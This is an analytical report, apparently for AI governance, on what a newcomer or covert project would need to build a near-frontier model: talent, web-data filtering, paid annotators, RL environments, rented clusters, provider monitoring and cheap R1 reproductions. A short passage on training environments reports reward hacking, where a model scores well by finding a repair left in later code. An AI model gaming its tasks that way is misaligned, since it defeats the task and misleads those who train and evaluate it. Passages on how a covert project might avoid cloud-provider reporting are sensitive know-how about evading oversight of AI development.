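| Group | Start | First near-frontier model | Time | Where its leaders had worked |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| xAI | July 2023 | Grok-2, December 2024 | 17 months | DeepMind, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft |
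| Meta's new laboratory | June 2025 | Muse Spark, April 2026 | 10 months | Scale AI, OpenAI, DeepMind, Meta |
| Mistral | June 2023 | Mistral Large 2, July 2024 | 13 months | DeepMind, Meta |
| Thinking Machines | February 2025 | none by July 2026 | over 17 months | OpenAI |
| Safe Superintelligence | June 2024 | none released | unknown | OpenAI |

The well-funded efforts that succeeded took between ten and seventeen months to produce a near-frontier model. Meta's ten months are a poor guide for a newcomer, because its new laboratory began with Meta's data centres and thousands of its engineers. xAI and Mistral were fast partly because they were working in 2023 and 2024, when a good team could get close to the frontier by making a standard kind of model larger. Reinforcement learning on long chains of reasoning had not yet become so important.

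All five groups relied heavily on people from existing laboratories, so they can't show what money can do without such people. DeepSeek is the closest to a test case because it trained its own staff. It took 19 months from its founding in May 2023 to reach V3, only slightly longer than xAI took to reach Grok-2. Tacit knowledge can therefore develop about as quickly outside the leading laboratories, at least in a group that has already run large clusters for years with a hedge fund's money.

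Staying at the frontier through spending alone seems to be harder than reaching it. In July 2026 Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 157.3 on the Epoch index, ahead of Grok 4.5 and Muse Spark 1.1. At the end of that month an update of DeepSeek's small V4-Flash scored 154.4, about the same as Muse Spark 1.1. Moonshot and DeepSeek had far fewer chips than Meta or xAI. Money can make up for inefficient methods for a while, as it did with Grok 3, but rivals with better methods can reach the same level for much less money.

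### Purchases closed to a covert project

Much of what Meta and xAI bought is available only to a buyer who can act in public. Meta's most effective spending was probably on hiring, and it could approach the best researchers at every rival because working for Meta was legal and prestigious. A covert project under a development ban would have neither advantage. It could approach only people it already trusted, and many of them would refuse. Extraordinary pay for well-known specialists would also be a warning sign to anyone enforcing the ban. The few people willing to join may not include a specialist the project needs, such as someone who has stabilized a very large training run.

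A project that hides its purpose couldn't take over companies either. The Scale AI and Cursor deals required lawyers, shareholders and public announcements, and each brought in a working team that no single job offer could have secured. xAI also depended on its suppliers' engineers. Nvidia and Supermicro had good reason to send their best people to a customer buying 100,000 chips and to publicize the result. A secret project can't explain its problems to a supplier as freely.

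The largest disadvantage of working covertly may be that a group would have to recover from a mistake as large as Llama 4 with the people it already had. When Llama 4 failed, Meta replaced its AI leadership, recruited from its rivals and had a competitive model within a year. xAI kept operating even as it lost many of its founders.

A newcomer that had to hide would therefore probably need longer than the ten to seventeen months in the table, if it succeeded at all. A company that already employed a skilled team before a ban would avoid most of these purchases. xAI, Meta and Mistral have struggled most with keeping up as the frontier advances, which neither company would have to do to reach a fixed capability level.

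## The data work: web filtering, paid annotators and training environments

Meta's biggest payment in its effort to catch up was for a stake in Scale AI, which organizes people to produce training data. No small team could afford that, but it may not need to, because anyone can now download enough filtered web text for a large pre-training run. Leading companies still pay for a lot of human labour, mostly for post-training, where workers now spend less time comparing a model's answers and more time writing tasks to train it on.

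### From web crawl to training set

Most web text in open training sets comes from Common Crawl, a public archive that has taken regular snapshots of the web since 2007. Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues turned 96 of these snapshots into FineWeb, an open set of English text, and describe the process in *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024). The paper has eight authors, all at Hugging Face.

| Step | Tokens left |
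| --- | --- |
| Extract the text; drop adult sites, other languages and repetitive pages | about 36 trillion |
| Remove near-duplicates within each snapshot | 20 trillion |
| Drop pages with signs of poor text | 15 trillion |
| Keep only educational pages (a separate set, FineWeb-Edu) | 1.3 trillion |

They tested each choice by training two models with 1.71 billion parameters on each version of the data, keeping everything else the same, and comparing average scores on eight benchmarks. Most filtering tests used about 28 billion tokens. In total, they trained more than 70 models in about 80,000 H100-hours, which would cost $160,000 at $2 an hour.

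To find near-duplicates, the software lists every run of five consecutive words on a page, turns each run into a number and keeps the smallest. Two pages get the same smallest number with probability s, the share of all their runs that appear on both. The software does this 112 times with different numbering rules, sorts the results into 14 groups of eight, and treats two pages as duplicates if all eight numbers in any group agree. The chance of that is:

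P = 1 − (1 − s^8)^14

Two pages that share half their runs have a 5 percent chance of a match. The chance rises to 77 percent if they share three quarters and 99 percent if they share 85 percent.

Removing more duplicates did not always help. When Penedo and colleagues removed duplicates across all 96 snapshots, they were left with only 4 trillion tokens and a model hardly better than one trained without deduplication. In one snapshot from 2013, the 10% of the text they kept was worse than the 90% they removed. They had started with the newest snapshot, so good pages that stayed online for years were presumably removed as duplicates from the older ones, where mostly advertising and lists of keywords remained. *DataComp-LM* (2024), which describes another open dataset, also reports that leftover duplicates did no apparent harm.

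Penedo and colleagues used the failed attempt to design filters. They compared the good and bad versions of the 2013 snapshot on more than 50 statistics, derived 16 possible filters from the differences, and kept the three that worked best in ablations. One drops pages where 12 percent or fewer of the lines end in punctuation. Together the three filters removed about 22 percent of the tokens and raised the average benchmark score by about 1 percent.

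A quality classifier had a much larger effect on tests of knowledge. The team had Meta's Llama 3 70B rate 460,000 pages for educational value, which would have taken human readers nearly four person-years at a minute a page. They then trained a small classifier to imitate the ratings and ran it over all 15 trillion tokens. Training on the pages that passed raised scores from 33 to 37 percent on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic subjects, and from 46 to 57 percent on ARC, a science test. Both models were very weak, since guessing gives 25 percent on MMLU. The filter also kept relatively more pages about education and history and fewer about business and entertainment, which may not suit every purpose.

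### Mixing the sources

A developer also has to decide how much of each kind of text to use. For OLMo 3, the Allen Institute's open model, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, describe a method that relies on many tiny models:

1. Divide the data into domains, for example 24 topics of web page.
2. Train about five models per domain, each with 30 million parameters, on 3 billion tokens mixed in random proportions.
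3. For each test task, fit a formula that predicts the result from the proportions.
4. Search for the mixture with the best predicted average, without repeating any domain more than about four to seven times.

For 24 topics, that means about 120 models:

C ≈ 120 × 6 × (3 × 10^7) × (3 × 10^9) ≈ 6.5 × 10^19 FLOP

This is less than a ten-thousandth of the compute for the largest OLMo 3 model. The resulting mixture had far more science and software text than the web does. In a trial with 1-billion-parameter models, it improved predictions by an average of 0.056 bits per byte of text, though results on 13 of 54 tasks got slightly worse.

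Ettinger and colleagues removed duplicates much more aggressively than the FineWeb team, cutting 38.7 billion web pages to 9.7 billion. They knew that good pages tend to have more copies, so they then repeated the pages their classifier rated highest, up to seven times. The final set had 5.9 trillion tokens, of which 76 percent came from web pages, 14 percent from academic PDFs and 7 percent from code.

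### What a newcomer can download

The OLMo 3 paper has 67 authors, 30 of them core contributors, and their work covered every stage of the model, including post-training. DatologyAI's work for Arcee involved 30 named people. A group therefore needs perhaps ten to thirty people to build a pre-training set from scratch, but most groups don't have to.

FineWeb has about as many tokens as DeepSeek used to train V3, and its software is public too. The Allen Institute released its pool of 9 trillion tokens, the mixture it trained on, the data for later stages and the training code. The strongest model trained on this data, OLMo 3.1 Think 32B, scored 78.1 percent on the 2025 AIME, while Alibaba's Qwen 3 32B scored 70.9 percent with about six times as many training tokens. Qwen did better on the science test GPQA, scoring 67.3 percent to OLMo's 57.5.

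The leaders still have data that these sets lack. FineWeb contains only English text. According to *DeepSeek-V4*, DeepSeek added more languages and more long documents, and it added data from agent tasks late in pre-training.

### Paid annotators

Early post-training took few people. For InstructGPT, the 2022 forerunner of ChatGPT, OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to write example answers and rank the model's answers. OpenAI then trained a separate model to predict their rankings and used it to score answers during reinforcement learning. Human judges preferred answers from a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to those from the original GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger.

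The volume of human annotation then grew quickly. Meta reported more than a million human comparisons for Llama 2 in 2023 and more than 10 million human-annotated examples for the first Llama 3 models in 2024, though the two counts may cover different kinds of work. If each comparison took five minutes, a million would keep about 40 people busy for a year.

Annotation firms now employ many doctors, lawyers and programmers. Scale AI had revenue of more than $1.4 billion in 2024, according to SemiAnalysis, before Meta absorbed most of the company. Its rivals have since grown fast, and the table shows their annualized revenue. Mercor's figure comes from 茄子 (2026), *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年*, a Chinese summary of reporting by The Information. The figures for Handshake and Micro1 come from Inc. Russia, citing TechCrunch, and Snorkel's comes from Reuters' *Snorkel AI valued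 at $3.5 billion amid surging demand*.

| Company | Annual rate of revenue in 2026 |
| --- | --- |
| Mercor | $2 billion |
| Handshake | over $1 billion |
| Micro1 | $500 million |
| Snorkel AI | over $350 million |

Mercor got about 91 percent of its revenue in the first half of 2026 from companies that build foundation models, and it paid roughly two thirds of its revenue to contractors. Micro1 seems to pay out a similar share, since it had only $150 million to $200 million in revenue left after paying its contractors.

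Counts of contractors are less informative. TrustList's *Mercor raises $750 million at a $20 billion valuation* repeats Mercor's claim of more than five million experts in its network, which probably means people who have signed up. A better guide is what Mercor pays them. At an assumed average of $75 an hour and 2,000 hours a year:

full-time workers ≈ (2/3 × $2 billion) / ($75 × 2,000) ≈ 8,900

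Many contractors work part-time, so the number of active people is probably several times higher. Snorkel draws on tens of thousands of specialists.

### Training environments

More of this work now goes into RL environments, the graded tasks that models practise on. Barber and Denain, writing for Epoch AI, collected answers from 18 people at environment suppliers and AI laboratories. Most said one task costs $200 to $2,000, though complex software tasks occasionally cost as much as $20,000. A simple copy of a website cost about $20,000, and one interviewee put a good copy of a product such as Slack at about $300,000. One copy can support hundreds of tasks.

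Estimates of total spending on environments differ widely. The Information reported in September 2025 that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on them in the following year. Wing VC's *RL Environments for Agentic AI*, an investor's analysis, put Anthropic's actual spending with suppliers of coding and computer-use environments at tens of millions of dollars a year and expected laboratories' spending to grow three- to fivefold into 2026. Even fivefold growth from $90 million would bring the total to only $450 million. Wing's figure covers only some suppliers, and Anthropic may not have spent the amount it discussed, so actual spending could be anywhere between the two estimates. Either amount is small compared with the roughly $19 billion that OpenAI was projected to spend on R&D compute in 2026.

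Good tasks are hard to produce in quantity. The most frequent complaint in the interviews was reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score without doing the task. For example, a model asked to repair a program may find the repair in a later version of the code left on the machine. Task writers usually need many tries to remove such loopholes. They also have to get the difficulty right, and some buyers want the model to succeed at least once in 64 or 128 attempts. If the model never succeeds, an expert may have to solve the task to show that it is possible.

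Finding experts was easier than managing them. Supervisors have to keep contractors motivated, confirm that someone has checked each task, and make sure contractors aren't using a language model to do the work. One founder thought that writing tasks depended more on knowing the subject and being good at instructing models than on knowing machine learning. A small team of engineers may therefore lack the right people even if it can train models well.

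Mechanize, a company that makes training environments, estimates that a laboratory spends about $2,400 on compute for each task it trains on. If a flawed task wastes all of that, a $200 check by an expert pays for itself as long as it catches a flaw in at least one task in twelve.

### Rules, synthetic data and AI graders

Developers have three main ways to use less human labour. The cheapest is to let a program check the answers, as DeepSeek did with R1-Zero. This works well where an answer is clearly right or wrong, as in mathematics and much of programming. However, people told Barber and Denain that mathematics tasks are easy to make but improve other abilities less. They also said that unit tests can't distinguish an elegant program from a clumsy one that works. DeepSeek still used annotators for R1.

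Synthetic data replaces some of the human writing. Ettinger and colleagues tested each candidate source by continuing to train a model on a small mixture, usually 5 billion tokens from the source and 5 billion of ordinary web text. For mathematics, they tried 25 sources in 80 such runs and kept five, four of them newly generated. The best-documented of the five, CraneMath, consists of mathematical web pages rewritten by one of Alibaba's Qwen models. After the CraneMath run, the model scored 18.5 points higher on MATH, a set of competition problems, than it had before the run, so part of the gain came from the extra training itself.

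The effects were smaller when the comparison model had trained on the same amount of ordinary web text. Training on multiple-choice questions that OpenAI's GPT-4o mini made from Reddit discussions added about 3 points on MMLU. Questions written from Wikipedia passages added nearly 2 points on a group of question-answering tests.

Ettinger and colleagues kept only one of the five kinds of synthetic text in Nvidia's Nemotron collection, the question-and-answer pairs, because the other four did worse than natural text. They also re-created an existing set of rewritten programs under a freer licence. At 5 billion tokens, their version added 5.0 points on HumanEval, a programming test, while the original added 10.3. Following a published procedure therefore does not guarantee the published gain, so a team still has to test the data it produces.

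AI graders score work that a simple program cannot check, such as essays. In V4's post-training, DeepSeek dropped the usual separate grading model trained on human comparisons. Instead, the model graded its own attempts against written criteria, and DeepSeek used reinforcement learning to improve both its answers and its grading. DeepSeek says this needed only a "minimal set" of human annotations. V4's author list has no data annotation group, whereas V3's had one with 30 people. That fits the claim, though DeepSeek may have moved annotators to another group or used an outside firm. A model that grades its own work can miss the same errors it missed when answering, so somebody has to check the grades.

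The evidence that experts still add something is mostly indirect. Mercor's revenue in the first half of 2026 was 70 percent higher than a year earlier, even as these substitutes improved. Laboratories with their own excellent models would be unlikely to pay so much for work those models could do as well. But revenue doesn't show which expert work raises a model's ability or by how much.

Suppliers now combine human and AI labour. At Snorkel, experts design tasks and grading criteria, and AI systems do much of the checking. Its chief executive, Alex Ratner, told Reuters that for the foreseeable future all useful data would involve some human input and require automation, the combination his company sells. Mercor spends three times as much on running AI models as on its employees' salaries, according to PYMNTS's *Mercor Raises $750 Million for AI Training Platform* (2026). The salary figure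 presumably excludes contractors' pay.

### Estimating the data workforce

A team following a known recipe could start from open datasets. Two to five engineers could prepare the pre-training text, and three to five more could handle post-training data and graders. The team might also buy 1,000 to 5,000 tasks at $1,000 each. If two thirds of that price goes to contractors at $75 an hour, each task takes about nine hours of work.

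The four firms in the revenue table sell about $3.85 billion of data and services a year, which is a starting point for estimating what a leading company spends. If nine tenths of those sales are to model developers, as at Mercor, and six to ten large buyers share them equally, each buyer spends about $350 million to $580 million. Surge AI and other suppliers would add to that, and the largest buyers spend more than the average, so $300 million to $1 billion seems reasonable. The figure for the leader's in-house staff in the table is a guess.

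| | Following a known recipe | Leading |
| --- | --- | --- |
| In-house data staff | 5 to 10 | 50 to 200 |
| Yearly spending on outside human data | $1 million to $5 million | $300 million to $1 billion |
| Outside labour, in full-time workers | 4 to 22 | 1,300 to 4,400 |

The weakest assumption about the follower is the number of tasks it buys. It might not need to buy any for mathematics and programming, where Prime Intellect's team of about twenty did well with automatic checks. Prime Intellect also pays outsiders bounties to build environments. Foody (2026), Mercor's chief executive, likewise argues in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* that a company starting from an open model needs only a fraction of a frontier laboratory's resources for post-training, though he wants to sell data to such companies. A follower that needs an agent to work reliably for hours in unfamiliar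 software might have to buy many more tasks than assumed here.

Followers can also save money by buying shared licences. Barber and Denain heard that exclusive rights to an environment cost four to five times as much as a shared licence, and Micro1 sells some ready-made sets to several customers. Such sales have become politically sensitive in the United States. Micro1's founder, Ali Ansari, said his company did not sell to Chinese developers and suggested that rivals' sales had helped Moonshot build Kimi K3. He was criticizing his competitors and offered no public proof. Chinese suppliers still seem to be small. Osawa, in *Why China’s Answer to Surge AI Got a $1 Billion Valuation*, put one such company's orders at $30 million in September 2026.

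Full-time equivalents understate how many people take part. If each contractor works 200 hours a year, about 45 to 220 people would work on the follower's purchased tasks, many times the size of its own data staff.

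## Rented GPU clusters and managed training services

Besides training data, a small team can buy much of the engineering that keeps a large training run going. Cloud companies rent out clusters of thousands of chips with staff to maintain them, and some sell services that handle the machines entirely. Customers then need fewer engineers, but the provider knows who they are and how much computing they use.

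### What an infrastructure team does

An infrastructure team first has to split the model over the chips. Meta's Llama 3 405B is a well-documented example. With the usual methods, training takes about 16 bytes of memory per parameter, which comes to 6.5 terabytes for this model. An H100 has 80 gigabytes, so the model would fill more than 80 chips before it had processed any text. In *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta reports that it cut each layer's matrices into 8 parts and the stack of layers into 16, so that 128 chips held one copy of the model. It then trained 128 copies side by side on different text:

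8 × 16 × 128 = 16,384 chips

The eight chips that shared a matrix sat in one server, where links are fastest, because they exchanged data most often. Copies of the model could be farther apart because they only had to combine their gradients once per step. Meta's engineers wrote a program to predict memory use and speed for different ways of dividing the work. The chips reached 41 percent of their peak speed.

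The chips work in step, so if one fails, the other 16,383 stop. The software therefore periodically saves a checkpoint, a copy of the run from which training can restart. After a failure, the team or its software finds the faulty server, swaps in a spare and restarts from the last checkpoint.

Chips that stop working are fairly easy to find, but chips that run slowly or make arithmetic errors can take days to find. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) describes a later Meta run on about 32,000 GPUs in which numerical errors caused 37 interruptions. Engineers traced all 37 to seven servers. In one case, 32 neighbouring parameters out of 2 trillion suddenly jumped in value, and the engineers used their position in the model to find the machine that held them.

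Small clusters have these problems too. Lablup (2026), in *From Detection to Recovery*, analysed the training of Solar Open, a Korean model with 102 billion parameters, on 504 of Nvidia's B200 chips. Three of the 63 servers accounted for more than half of the times operators took a server out of use. A storage bottleneck appeared only when about 60 servers ran together, and tests on two to four servers had not revealed it. Five companies, including the storage supplier and Nvidia's Korean branch, had to pool their monitoring data to find the cause.

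### Time between failures

During 54 days of Llama 3's training, Meta recorded 419 unexpected interruptions, one every 3.1 hours. About 78 percent came from confirmed or suspected hardware faults. If chips fail independently, the expected time between failures is:

T = M / N

Here N is the number of chips and M is the average number of chip-hours per failure. For Llama 3, M is about 51,000 hours, or nearly six years for a single chip. The same rate would mean one failure every 25 hours on 2,048 chips, the number DeepSeek used for V3, and one every half hour on 100,000 chips.

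Other clusters give broadly similar results. The table includes a projection for an older Meta cluster from *Revisiting Reliability in Large-Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters* (Kokolis, Kuchnik and colleagues, 2024). The figure for the later Meta run assumes eight chips per server.

| Cluster | Chips | Time between failures | Same rate on 2,048 chips |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3 | 16,384 H100s | 3.1 hours | 25 hours |
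| Later Meta run | about 32,000 GPUs | 2.6 hours | 41 hours |
| Solar Open | 504 B200s | 78 hours | 19 hours |
| Meta research cluster | 16,384 A100s (projected) | 1.8 hours | 14 hours |

A team with 2,048 chips should therefore expect a failure every day or two. Failures could be more frequent, since Kokolis and colleagues also report that actual jobs on 1,024 chips failed every 7.9 hours, about a quarter of the interval their projection implies.

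How much these failures cost depends on the checkpoints. Frequent saving wastes time on writing, and infrequent saving means repeating more work after a failure. Kokolis and colleagues give a standard approximation for the best interval:

interval ≈ √(2 × w × T)

Here w is how long training stops for each save. If w is five minutes and T is 25 hours, the best interval between saves is about two hours. Saving then takes 4 percent of the time, and repeated work and ten-minute restarts take about 5 percent. With the same save and restart times, a cluster of 16,384 chips would lose about a quarter of its time. Meta kept the loss below 10 percent by making saving and restarting faster. It had also automated the work so thoroughly that people had to intervene significantly only three times in the 54 days.

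The usual approach of restarting the whole training run after each failure becomes impractical at 100,000 chips. Salpekar and colleagues expected a failure every 18 minutes and a 10-minute restart after each one, which would leave 44 percent of the time for training. They raised the share to 80 percent by redesigning the software so that only the affected copy of the model restarts while the others continue. A team with 2,000 chips can do without this kind of engineering, so a group that only wants to reach a fixed capability level with a modest cluster has considerably less infrastructure work to do.

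### Three levels of service

The simplest service is a set of bare servers in somebody else's data centre. The provider supplies power, cooling and repairs, and the customer installs and runs all the software.

In a managed cluster, the provider also sets up the network and storage, runs the scheduler (the program that assigns jobs to machines) and monitors the hardware. Lambda's *1-Click Clusters* promises that "we handle the complexities of operating your cluster". The customer still writes the training program and decides how to split the model, which can be a lot of work. When the Solar Open team went from 16 servers to 60, its processing speed at first fell by 22 percent, and a mismatch between number formats was slowing it further. A provider's engineers may help with such problems, as Prime Intellect's did for Arcee, but a standard contract doesn't include that kind of help.

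A training interface takes over nearly everything else. Thinking Machines launched one called Tinker in October 2025. The customer writes an ordinary Python program on its own computer, and the program sends instructions to the company's clusters. Sacra's *Thinking Machines*, a profile for investors, lists the main ones:

1. "forward_backward" runs a batch of examples through the model and calculates how each trainable parameter should change.
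2. "optim_step" makes the change.
3. "sample" has the current model write text, which the customer's own grader can score for reinforcement learning.
4. "save_state" stores a checkpoint, which the customer can download.

The customer chooses the data, the grading and the order of these steps. Tinker assigns the chips and recovers from crashes, according to *Fine-Tuning Simplified*. InfoQ's *Thinking Machines Releases Tinker API for Flexible Model Fine-Tuning* (2025) reported that customers switch models by changing one name in the program.

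The staff numbers in the next table are guesses. The first is based on volunteer projects such as GPT-NeoX-20B, for which five people built the training system.

| Service | Work left to the customer | Infrastructure staff |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bare servers | Scheduler, storage, fault-finding, restarts, training program | 5 to 10 |
| Managed cluster | Training program, splitting the model, part of the fault-finding | 2 to 5 |
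| Training interface | None beyond the training loop | 0 to 1 |

No provider offers to judge whether an experiment worked, choose the training data or decide what to do when the error suddenly rises, so a team must employ researchers to do this whichever level of service it buys.

### Prices and sizes

Chips have become more expensive to rent in 2026.

| Price per GPU-hour | H100 | B200 |
| --- | --- | --- |
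| Market rate, August 2026 | near $3 | $5.50 to $5.80 |
| Nebius, on demand, October 2026 | $4.50 | $8.50 |
| CoreWeave, list price, June 2026 | $6.16 | $8.60 |

The market rates come from the data firm Silicon Data, as reported in *Какая амортизация GPU?* (2026), a Russian news article. Asianet Newsable's *NBIS Stock Rallies As Neocloud Operator Hikes Prices* gives the Nebius prices, and CoreWeave publishes its own. CoreWeave offers discounts of up to 60 percent to customers who commit to a certain amount of use, and its price list includes no charge for cluster management software.

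Estimates of the increase differ. Silicon Data's figures imply that H100 rents rose by roughly half between January and August and B200 rents by about 15 percent. Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* cites a later estimate of 35 percent for the H100 and 120 percent for the B200. The two estimates probably cover different deals, and B200 prices may also have jumped after August.

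The imaginary model in the first section cost $5 million at $2 an hour. It would now cost about $7.5 million at the market rate, $11 million at Nebius and $15 million at CoreWeave's list price, or $6 million with CoreWeave's largest discount. Management adds relatively little to the bill. SemiAnalysis' *ClusterMAX 2.0*, a ranking of cloud providers, says CoreWeave can charge 10 to 15 percent more for managed clusters than its direct rivals. On a bill of $10 million, that is $1 million to $1.5 million, roughly the cost of employing a few experienced engineers for a year.

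The available clusters are large enough for such a run. An August 2025 version of Lambda's *AI cloud pricing* offered 16 to more than 2,000 H100s or B200s for two weeks to a year. CoreWeave's clusters scale to 110,000 newer chips, according to Converge Digest. But getting a cluster at short notice may be difficult. *CoreWeave GPU Pricing 2026*, by the competitor Spheron, quotes CoreWeave's finance chief as saying early in the year that the company's 2026 capacity was "largely sold out".

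### Fine-tuning and pre-training

Training interfaces like Tinker make it easy to fine-tune an existing model, but Tinker's customers can't pre-train a new one. They have to start from a model on its list. The largest in Thinking Machines' *Tinker*, the post that opened the service to everyone, was Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, with a trillion parameters. Tinker also trains only a small addition to the model, using a method called low-rank adaptation (LoRA):

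W_new = W + B × A

W is one of the model's matrices and stays fixed, while the customer trains two thin matrices, B and A. If W has 4,096 rows and columns and the thin side of B and A is 32, B and A together contain 1.6 percent as many numbers as W. This works well for teaching a model a style or a narrow skill, but a new model starts from random numbers, and pre-training has to change all of them.

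Tinker charges by the token. *Tinker Model Pricing* (Huynh, 2026), a post for another cloud company, says that since July 2026 the price of training Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, has been $0.44 per million tokens. At that price, fine-tuning it on 100 million tokens would cost $44. If Tinker allowed pre-training, 15 trillion tokens would cost $6.6 million. The same computation would cost about $2 million on H100s at $3 an hour and 30 percent of peak speed. This fits Huynh's estimate that Tinker costs two to four times as much as raw computing for small models.

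A group that wants to pre-train a model therefore has to rent or own a cluster and employ people who can write a training program for it. It could adapt a published model without infrastructure engineers, but the starting model largely determines how capable the result can be.

### What a provider knows about its customers

Every provider has to know how many chips each customer used, and for how long, to bill for them. *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service*, a comment by Heim and Egan on American export controls, argues that ordinary billing already lets providers monitor and limit each customer's computing. A bill for 2,048 H100s over 54 days would imply between 1.4 × 10^24 and 3.3 × 10^24 operations, assuming the chips ran at 15 to 35 percent of peak speed. The bill would not show whether the customer used the chips to train a model or to answer users' questions.

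The provider of a managed service can see more of what a customer is doing. CoreWeave monitors the performance of its chips in real time. The monitoring system on the Solar Open cluster collected 751 kinds of measurement, and Lablup could later identify 523 separate checkpoint events. Regular saves by hundreds of machines at once are a fairly clear sign of a training run. With Tinker, the provider also receives the training examples, runs the model on its own machines and stores the results, so it could in principle examine what a customer is teaching the model.

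Renting and running a cluster involves people as well as software. On its price list, Lambda tells customers to talk to its team even for a cluster of 16 chips. On a cluster of 2,000 chips, somebody has to deal with a faulty machine every day or two.

### Identification and reporting rules

Providers know a good deal about their customers, but the United States does not yet seem to have a general rule that makes them report large training runs. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule that would require American cloud companies and their foreign resellers to verify the identity of foreign customers (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2024). They would also have to report any transaction with a foreigner that could result in the training of a large AI model with potential uses in cyberattacks, according to Gibson Dunn's *U.S. Commerce Department Poised to Dramatically Expand Compliance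 Requirements*. Gina Raimondo, then commerce secretary, told Reuters that "we can't have non-state actors or China" using American clouds to train models, BTW Media reported.

The proposal rested on two executive orders, and President Trump revoked one of them in January 2025. The rule was still not final in May 2026, according to *KYC for Cloud and AI Providers*, a post by VOVE ID, which sells identity checks. If the Commerce Department finishes it, providers will have a year to comply. The post also says that since January 2026, American export licences for advanced AI chips have required sellers to check their customers. That requirement applies to exported chips, and the proposed cloud rule covers only foreign customers, so neither would require a provider to report an American group that rents a cluster in the United States.

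A development ban would presumably close this gap, since a provider can report a large training run without any new equipment. A covert project that rented its chips would then rely on its provider, a company with its own staff, records and legal duties, not to report it. A project that owned its chips would avoid that risk, but inspectors might still find the cluster, and the project would have to employ the repair technicians and five to ten infrastructure engineers that a provider would otherwise supply.

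## Reproducing R1: copying a known recipe and finding a new one

A team that has rented a cluster can follow a published method or look for a better one, which takes far more experimenting. Around the time DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, several small groups built their own reasoning models, and claimed costs as low as $450 and $30 made headlines. These projects are good evidence of how cheap copying can be, but each copied only a small part of the work.

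### Four cheap reasoning models

The first of these models came out shortly before R1. NovaSky, a team at the University of California, Berkeley, wanted to match o1-preview, an early version of OpenAI's reasoning model. According to NovaSky's *Sky-T1*, the team had QwQ, a reasoning model from Alibaba, solve problems in mathematics and programming, and discarded the solutions with wrong answers. It used the resulting 17,000 examples to fine-tune Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an ordinary Alibaba model. Choosing the examples took some trial and error. Training on a few thousand mathematics problems raised the model's score on the 2024 AIME from 16.7 to 43.3 percent. Adding programming solutions lowered the score to 36.7 percent, and adding harder problems in both subjects brought it back to 43.3.

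In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained a reasoning model on only 1,000 examples. They had Google's Gemini write out its reasoning for 59,000 questions and kept 1,000 that were hard, varied and well formatted. They also made the finished model think longer. When it is about to stop reasoning, the software adds the word "Wait" instead, and the model often then finds its own mistake. This raised its AIME score from 50.0 to 56.7 percent.

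TinyZero, by Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), trained a model with reinforcement learning instead of another model's solutions, as DeepSeek had done with R1-Zero. It covered only Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. A model with 3 billion parameters learned to try different combinations and check its own arithmetic. Jiayi Pan, who led the work, put the cost at $30, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI research team claims to reproduce DeepSeek core technologies for $30*.

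The most ambitious project was Open R1, Hugging Face's attempt to reproduce everything DeepSeek had withheld. *Open R1* (2025) sets out three steps: fine-tune small models on R1's solutions, repeat the reinforcement learning behind R1-Zero, and then repeat R1's full multi-stage training. By late May 2025 only the first step was complete.

| Project | Authors | Starting model | Training examples | Cost of final training | AIME 2024 score (percent) |
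| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sky-T1 | not published | Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 17,000, from QwQ | $450 | 43.3 |
| s1 | 10 | Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 1,000, from Gemini | about $20 | 56.7 |
| TinyZero | 6 | Qwen2.5, 3 billion parameters | number puzzles, no solutions | $30 | none reported |
| Open R1 | not published | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 350,000, from R1 | not published | 52.7 |

The s1 figure assumes $3 per GPU-hour, about what NovaSky paid, for 26 minutes on 16 H100s.

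All four started from weights that Alibaba had pre-trained and given away. Fine-tuning s1 took at most 2.5 × 10^19 FLOP, the total if the chips had run at peak speed. Pre-training the Allen Institute's OLMo 3, a model of the same size, took about 45,000 times as much.

The costs in the table also exclude generating the examples. Hugging Face generated 800,000 solutions with R1 for an early version of its data set, at 15 to 25 solutions per hour on each H100. That works out to 32,000 to 53,000 GPU-hours, or $96,000 to $160,000 at $3 an hour. It is also 22 to 36 percent of the GPU-hours DeepSeek reported for training R1. Muennighoff and colleagues needed Gemini's answers to all 59,000 questions before they could choose the best 1,000.

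The scores need some caution too. The AIME for 2024 has 30 questions, so one question is worth 3.3 points, and for a model that gets half of them right the standard error is:

√(0.5 × 0.5 / 30) ≈ 9 percentage points

Averaging over many attempts removes only part of this uncertainty. DeepSeek's distilled 7-billion-parameter model scored 43.3, 50.8 and 51.3 percent in different tests by Hugging Face, and 55.5 percent in DeepSeek's. Open R1's 1.4-point lead over that model is therefore weak evidence that it is better, though the two are clearly close.

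Some of the headlines also compared the models with the wrong baseline. Campus Technology's *UC Berkeley Announces Sky-T1-32B Open Source AI Model* (2025) named o1 among the models that Sky-T1 beat on the AIME. NovaSky had compared Sky-T1 with o1-preview, which scored 40.0 percent, not with the full o1, which scored 74.4 percent.

### What a student model learns from its teacher

Three of the four projects relied on distillation. The stronger model, or teacher, writes a solution, and the weaker one, the student, learns to predict it token by token. Training reduces this quantity:

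loss = −[log p(y_1) + log p(y_2) + ... + log p(y_T)]

Here y_1 to y_T are the tokens of the teacher's solution, and p(y_t) is the probability the student assigns to token t given the question and the preceding tokens. The loss is lowest when the student's token probabilities match the teacher's.

This is much cheaper than reinforcement learning because the student doesn't have to find the solution itself. But the loss gives it no credit for solving a problem the teacher could not solve, or for solving one in a better way. The students that Muennighoff and colleagues compared all scored below their teachers on the 2024 AIME:

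| Student | Examples | Student's score | Teacher | Teacher's score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sky-T1 | 17,000 | 43.3 | QwQ | 50.0 |
| s1 | 1,000 | 56.7 | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 60.0 |
| Bespoke-32B | 17,000 | 63.3 | R1 | 79.8 |
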